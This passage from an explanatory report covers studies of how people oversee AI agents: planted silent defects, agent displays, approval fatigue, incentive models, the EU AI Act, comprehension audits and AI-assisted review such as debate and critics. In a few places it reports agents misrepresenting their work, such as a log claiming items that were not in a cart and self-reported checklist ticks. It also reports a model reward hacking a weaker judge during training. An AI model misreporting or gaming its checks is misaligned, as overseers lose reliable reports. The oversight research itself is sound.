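In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35 cases they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26 cases, and in two more cases they fixed it in other ways.

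Activity is a poor measure of oversight. Programmers who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8, though part of the difference could be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish programmers who fixed the defect from those who missed it.

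Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating work does not seem to teach people how to check it. This makes any loss of programming skill from relying on agents more worrying.

### After a visible failure

Several participants said that a visible failure made them more careful. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this only as a suggestion that renewed attention fades quickly, because the group with a correct task in between had just six people.

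Programmers who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed close to 40% of silent defects. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40% instead of falling to 9%. The groups were small, so chance or differences between the people in them may explain much of the gap. The groups also had different tasks, although the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

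Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw how their three first-round solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they did not check more often. Their confidence barely changed. Practice and suspicion could each explain some of the improvement. For example, one participant who had failed a task thought "there might be a trap in the questions".

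The 39% is not an estimate for professional code review. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and only seven rated themselves advanced, the tasks were much smaller than real projects, and one participant said they checked less because little was at stake. However, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably a far larger share than someone reviewing a good agent's work would see. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so detection in ordinary work could be worse.

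### A clearer display

If reviewers miss errors because an agent's record is hard to read, a clearer record should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

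In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps alongside screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded the agent putting three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. A participant believed the log, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had trusted a panel light.

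The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so some of this difference may come from easier tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often commented that the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps to explain the flowchart's poor result, since a process can look reasonable even when one of its steps contains a mistake.

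For the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the published averages.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
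| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not improve the detection rate. The slight rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster, which would help a reviewer with a long queue, but they felt more confident in their judgment when they missed an error, so they would have less reason to look again.

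The checklist may have added to this false confidence. It marked requirements with green ticks based on the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The study was small, and the uncertainty range for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have made results for the two displays more similar than they would be in daily use.

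### Right answers from wrong methods

So far, the standard has been whether the final result is correct, but in science and many other fields the method matters too. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on routine analysis.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the same method could give a wrong result if the agent picked a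 less typical fly.

Another error came from a difference between programming languages. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the program will still run and produce a plausible graph.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

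The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check for another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Like a symptom-based procedure in a control room, the check can detect a problem without identifying the cause. But it would not reveal labels that were off by a single frame.

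According to Passi and Singh, overseers need to know what an agent can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, control what it is allowed to do, and step in before it does damage. They argue that developers tend to provide ways of stepping in, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, but neglect the knowledge people need to decide when to use them. Their cases show how errors get past a reviewer, but not how often. These scientists were looking for faults in the agents, so they probably examined the work more closely than ordinary users would.

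### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the inattention that sets in after many such requests "approval fatigue". It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

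Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore used the planted-error method. A research vendor paid 1,053 people to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

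Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated AI reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own files. This could make the overall detection rate lower than it would be in real use, but it does not readily explain why the rate fell during a session. That fall could partly reflect differences between people, if those who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

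The type of approval an agent requests may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People can compare a plan with their own aims more easily than a technical command. The difference in rejection rates supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that agents submit larger units of work for review. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because they have found an error, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

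Many users also avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain.News.

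Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, but the interruption rate does not show whether users stepped in at the right moments, and they would have no reason to interrupt if a defect gave no visible sign.

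### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

An employer might keep reviewers attentive by paying them for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. The employer usually cannot see how hard a reviewer is concentrating, and a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that checking an item costs a reviewer €1 worth of effort and reveals any error. The reviewer receives a bonus if the finished item is correct. A reviewer who approves the item unread still gets the bonus unless the AI has made a mistake, so checking pays only if

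bonus × AI error rate ≥ cost of effort.

The smallest bonus that works is therefore the cost of effort divided by the error rate. In the table, each missed error costs the employer €2,000.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per item | Average loss prevented per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 | €200 |
| 1% | €100 | €20 |
| 0.1% | €1,000 | €2 |

At an error rate of 10%, the employer gains by paying for the check. At 1%, it would have to pay €100 for a check that takes only €1 of effort and prevents an average loss of €20, so it does better without one. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, firms may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on it alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

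The result depends on how the employer pays. In this simple version, a reward of €100 for each real error caught would cost only €1 per item on average at a 1% error rate. But the employer would need a reliable way to confirm each catch, and reviewers could go a long time without earning anything. The employer could also plant errors. If this raised the share of flawed items from 1% to 5%, the necessary reward would fall from €100 to €20, though reviewers would spend part of their time on the planted errors.

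Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that AI is cheaper to oversee when it fails in predictable places. Suppose all the errors in the 1% case occur in a recognisable tenth of the items. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a €10 bonus is enough, and nobody needs to check the rest. For 100 items, the employer would pay €100 instead of €10,000. Silent defects make the error-prone items hard to recognise, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were about equally confident whether or not the code was sound.

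The model explains why reviewers might not try, but lack of effort was only part of the problem in that experiment. Most of the programmers made some extra effort, but many of them ran the wrong test. A reviewer who is offered a bonus may spend longer on the billing code, but would still need to know to try a refund.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes developers of high-risk AI systems responsible for designing them so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people assigned to oversight must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

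1. understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse the output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards. Ordinary coding agents are not usually high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover most of the work in these studies. The experiments are still relevant to whether the article's requirements are likely to be enough.

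The requirement to remain aware of automation bias looks weak on its own. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the automatic checks were incomplete, but they still missed most silent defects. Participants checked better after seeing their own failures, which suggests that regular feedback on planted errors would do more than a warning. The power to override or stop a system also helps only if people notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command with one click, but 86% approved it.

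Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate. Even if a company provides a clear display, a training course and a stop button, its reviewers might still miss nearly half of the errors, as participants did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which could be read more strictly to mean that a company must test its overseers. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Bastani and Cachon's model gives a financial reason to expect this, because a company that must have an overseer may still find it too expensive to keep that person attentive.

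The Act puts part of the burden on the developer, as Passi and Singh also recommend. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently caught 54% of wrong identifications, both would miss about 21%. But two people who look at the same misleading display are likely to make the same mistake, so the figure could be much closer to the 46% that one person would miss.

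## Human understanding of AI-written research at AI companies

AI companies use their own agents to write the code and run the experiments for their next models. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a mistake in this work can end up inside a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and correcting it requires retraining. The researchers who direct the agents are often the first people who could catch such a mistake.

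Anthropic told investors in the autumn 2026 prospectus for its share listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer averaged over 45 times its 2024 level between July and September.

The increase looked much smaller between April and June, when a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Output probably grew after that, but the two figures may also measure different things. For example, if nine in ten engineers produce 8 times as much code as before and the tenth runs enough agents to produce 400 times as much, the average increase is about 47 times, although the typical engineer is still at 8.

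OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts the time agents spend working. Before June, their total running time was less than the research staff's working hours. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but check this work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it.

The agents' reliability varies widely between tasks. In November, OpenAI said the agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). If these differences are stable, reviewers can concentrate on the weak areas, and oversight is cheapest under those conditions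 in Bastani and Cachon's model.

People still take part in most of the work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

However, a researcher can tell an agent to try again because a result looks wrong, without knowing what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues make this point about the intervention figures, and about Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under the definition Anthropic used, a person supervises, corrects and approves the work Claude leads, but need not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

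### More code or harder code

Counting lines of code overstates how much research gets done. When Anthropic engineers were merging eight times as much code, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that their own output had risen about fourfold. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (jamesbrandecon, 2026) summarises a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI use raised the number of lines more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. But reviewers still need time to read lines that add little to the product.

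AI-written code may be simpler than code written by people. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and by three AI models. The AI-written samples were about seven lines shorter on average, simpler in structure, and more repetitive. They also contained more high-risk security flaws, such as passwords written into the code and command injection, which lets an attacker's input run as an instruction to the computer. Such a flaw can fit in a single line, so code that is easy to read can still be dangerous.

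Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that comparison, and automatic scanners found the flaws by looking for suspicious patterns, which are not always exploitable. The samples were also isolated pieces of code, whereas a researcher has to understand how the many pieces work together. Simple functions can interact in complicated ways, particularly when several agents write them at once. The company figures clearly show that volume has grown, but they don't measure how much these interactions have grown.

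### Fewer comments per line

No leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence in public code. They analysed 2,135 projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers propose changes to code and others can comment before the changes are merged. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. By the last quarter of that period, at least 17% of proposed changes showed signs of AI use.

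The table covers merged changes that someone other than the author had reviewed. It leaves out changes from accounts that submit them in bulk. The first row gives the published rates, and the other two are calculated from the published counts.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted | June 2026, no AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 772 | 603 |
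| Human comments per change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the drop came from changes getting larger. If reviewers had kept leaving 1.45 comments per change, the rate per line for AI-assisted changes would still have fallen to 47%.

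Which measure is fairer depends on what the extra lines do. The analysis counts automatically generated files, which a reviewer can often skim safely. But if the extra lines add new behaviour, a careful reviewer should have more to say about a change twice as long.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing leaves no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have dealt with the trivial points. The analysis did not count remarks in reviewers' overall summaries. Nobody planted errors in these projects, so the share of flaws that reviewers caught is unknown, and a fall in comments does not prove that more flaws got through.

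The fall in comments per line does show that written human review has not kept up with the volume of code. In June 2026, reviewers left about twice as many comments as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines. The June 2026 totals cover more projects, but comments per line fell by similar amounts in the projects that were active throughout.

It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group with no detected AI includes an unknown amount of AI-written code. Reviewers with a long queue may also hurry through every review, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

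Human review was least common for the 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Another person had reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024, but only a fifth by June 2026. Much of that decline came from a shift in the mix of projects, since the reviewed share was still 44% in projects active throughout the period. Many of the changes may also have been routine updates, but Bodkin and colleagues did not classify their content.

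Other evidence suggests that people are reviewing more of agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Yet in 40% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human-written changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from such records whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

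### A minimum level of understanding

A company cannot tell from review records whether anyone understood the work, so it would have to test people directly. Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding people need for their oversight to be more than a formality. People would periodically have to show, without AI help, that they were above the threshold, and their organisation would have to act if they were not. Irving and Askell had suspected that a similar threshold applies to the judges of AI debates.

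A sharp threshold is plausible for a single flaw, since a programmer who never thinks of testing a refund will not find the billing defect, however long they search. Over many flaws, the decline is probably gradual. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose steadily with their skill, with no obvious point at which oversight began to work. An organisation may still need to set a threshold, but where to set it is partly a choice about how many missed errors to tolerate.

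According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues do not specify how to apply the threshold at an AI company or what would make it binding. Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, is meant to do both. It would work as follows:

1. Auditors with access to the company's code, documents and plans choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with fewer review comments.
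2. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer on each important point.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
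5. After a failure, the company halts any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it has closed the gap. The halt stays in force during an appeal. Repeated failures lead the company to suspend the unit's right to release anything and to withdraw affected releases.

The test covers the parts that people design, such as the code, the experiments and the reasons for each decision. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already knows. A failure carries no personal penalty, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

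Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the exam with an invented case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments, scores them and sends the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, the automatic tests pass, and a person has reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. He or she says the scoring leaves out runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped before its safety test would therefore get a typical safety score and could still rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the exam.

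In a second invented case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run, but can explain what happened and which causes remain possible, and had logged the problem as unresolved. The team passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous. The audit measures whether people understand their work, not whether the work is right. A defect that causes no visible error can go undetected if the team and the auditors share a blind spot and nobody asks the question that would expose it.

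### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance p of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, the auditors need to check 17 to have at least a 99% chance of finding a failure (ln(0.01)/ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up).

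| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed does not depend on the total number of contributions. If agents produce ten times as much work and the failure rate stays the same, 17 audits are still enough, whereas ordinary review would need ten times the hours. Sampling is one of the few kinds of human oversight that does not take more time as the volume of work grows.

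But sampling doesn't do most of what review is supposed to do. It can reveal that a company is losing its understanding of its own research, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous change. If one contribution out of 10,000 contains a serious flaw, 17 random audits have a 0.17% chance of even selecting it. And if all 17 audits pass, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

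The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. The sample must also be random, since 17 audits of one careful team would reveal little about other teams.

### Whether the audits would work

No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months, roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours, excluding the time to set up access and train the auditors. At the same rate, the 90 audits needed for a failure rate of 5% would take about eight auditors three months.

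These sums are small for a large AI company. The halt would be the expensive part because it could delay a major release, but the pilot would not include it. The pilot could therefore show whether the exam is practical, but not whether a company would go through with a halt if the result required one.

Teams could rehearse for audits. Auditors can guard against this by giving short notice, asking follow-up questions that a prepared answer does not cover, and requiring people to disclose anything they learned after the work was finished. These measures should make it hard to cram for an audit of a large project. Over time, though, a team might have an agent write a briefing on every contribution and study the briefings in case of an audit. The audit will have done some good if people learn from the briefings, but if they learn only the answers to likely questions, their results will no longer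 show how well they understand the work, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

Even the prospect of an audit might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. We don't know whether a small chance of an audit each quarter would have the same effect.

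Like everyone else, the auditors have a great deal of material to review. One contribution can comprise hundreds of agent runs, and the auditors may use AI to study it, so they could miss whatever the AI misses. A review board would watch for auditors who rely on AI too heavily. The pilot would also have two auditors grade each audit separately and aim for 90% agreement, but they could agree on a wrong grade.

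If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean that staff understand their work or that the exam is too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. A variant of the planted-error method might do so. Some volunteers would only skim the work they were to be questioned about, and the auditors would question them without knowing which volunteers had skimmed, then check how many of those passed.

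Auditors may also lack independence. Few organisations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do may depend on it for income or continued access. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest because the sellers of mortgage securities paid them to rate those securities. Bodkin and colleagues propose that the law eventually require the audits and prevent companies from choosing their auditors.

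### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have started to give such auditors the access they need. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but work within an agreed scope.

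These evaluators could notice what a visitor would miss, such as a team that approves changes faster than anyone could read them. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work. Nuclear regulators inspect the plant and also license the people who run the reactor. The comparison is imperfect because reactor operators answer questions about a machine whose principles are well established, while AI researchers often work on systems that nobody fully understands.

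Anthropic has accepted part of the argument. According to Europa Press, it says in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It also warns that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Random quarterly audits could give a useful earlier warning that people's understanding was falling behind, provided the company had agreed beforehand what it would stop in that case.

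## AI assistants that help people check AI

Auditors and reviewers who can't read everything that AI systems produce can ask another AI for help. This assistant can argue one side of a question before a judge, criticise a piece of work, or handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. Researchers have tested all three, and the results depend heavily on what people do when the assistant is wrong.

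### Debates before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The basic version worked as follows:

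1. The judge chose between a true and a false statement and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. The judge read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. In each round the copies wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of replying last.
3. The judge chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Before the debate, 41.3% of judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. That group's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

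Guessing between two options is right 50% of the time. The debate group started below that because the researchers made sure that about half the judges held a false belief about the general topic, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brought judges up to the level of guessing. The percentages also imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores.

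Judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% chose correctly after reading it. Among the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were correct. By contrast, programmers who missed a silent defect in an agent's code were about as confident as those whose code had no such defect.

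Combining several judges' decisions also helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of different models, they tended to give up wrong answers more often than correct ones. An organisation that replaces its human judges with several copies of one model could therefore end up with judges that agree with each other but are not accurate.

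*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with human judges, found the same contrast on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser. Older results were mixed. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help judges, but in 2023, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

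### Critics in training and in court

A critic looks only for flaws. It can help because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. For example, a programmer who never thought of testing a refund can still run the test if a critic suggests it.

Google DeepMind used a critic to train a model to solve maths problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the procedure:

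1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes accept it, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, but those answers would not be available for the tasks where oversight is hardest.

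The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Irving and Askell had worried about this kind of exploitation when they asked whether people could judge debates well. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, so their result doesn't answer that question.

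In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied people working with an AI critic on court files. They built the assistant for cases in Los Angeles in which a company claims a debt and the defendant does not respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

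The assistant finds relevant passages in the file, then suggests whether the case meets each requirement and links to those passages. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster when they used it. They gained most on requirements that took long searches, where a link to the right page saves the most work.

An AI assistant can raise reviewers' average accuracy even when they follow some of its bad advice. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time unaided and the assistant is right in 95% of cases. If good advice raises the reviewers' accuracy to 95% and bad advice lowers it to 50%, their overall accuracy still rises to about 93%. They would look like better overseers even though they catch far fewer of the assistant's mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

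### Passing on only the doubtful cases

An AI reviewer can also judge each case, state its confidence, and pass the case to a person if that confidence is below a threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls such combinations of human and AI ratings hybridisation. Passing cases on raises accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

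*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dividing questions between people and an AI improves on the AI alone. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. The AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best method of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have scored only about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance.

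Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

In another form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones. This worked well on long documents but did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and never asked whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. The participants were not experts and the AI was a small model, GPT-5-mini, so specialists working with a more capable model might do better.

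Google DeepMind had more success with a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI with a search engine to check 1,918 factual sentences that another AI had written. The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those checks that agreed. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or less went to people.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful ones |
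|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences passed to unaided people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences passed to people who saw its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People beat the AI by about 11 points on the doubtful sentences, which were 15% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points. The same arithmetic explains why the method helped so little in Xu and colleagues' study, where the AI could not identify which of its answers were doubtful.

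The form of help mattered as much as the division of work. When people saw only search results and quotations, their individual accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on sentences it had misjudged. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, a simple kind of debate, neither raised nor lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

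Even the best form of help stopped working as people gained experience. Unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By the last round, showing evidence made no clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation that tests an assistant only once could keep using it after it has started to make people less accurate.

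### AI reviewers of code and scientific papers

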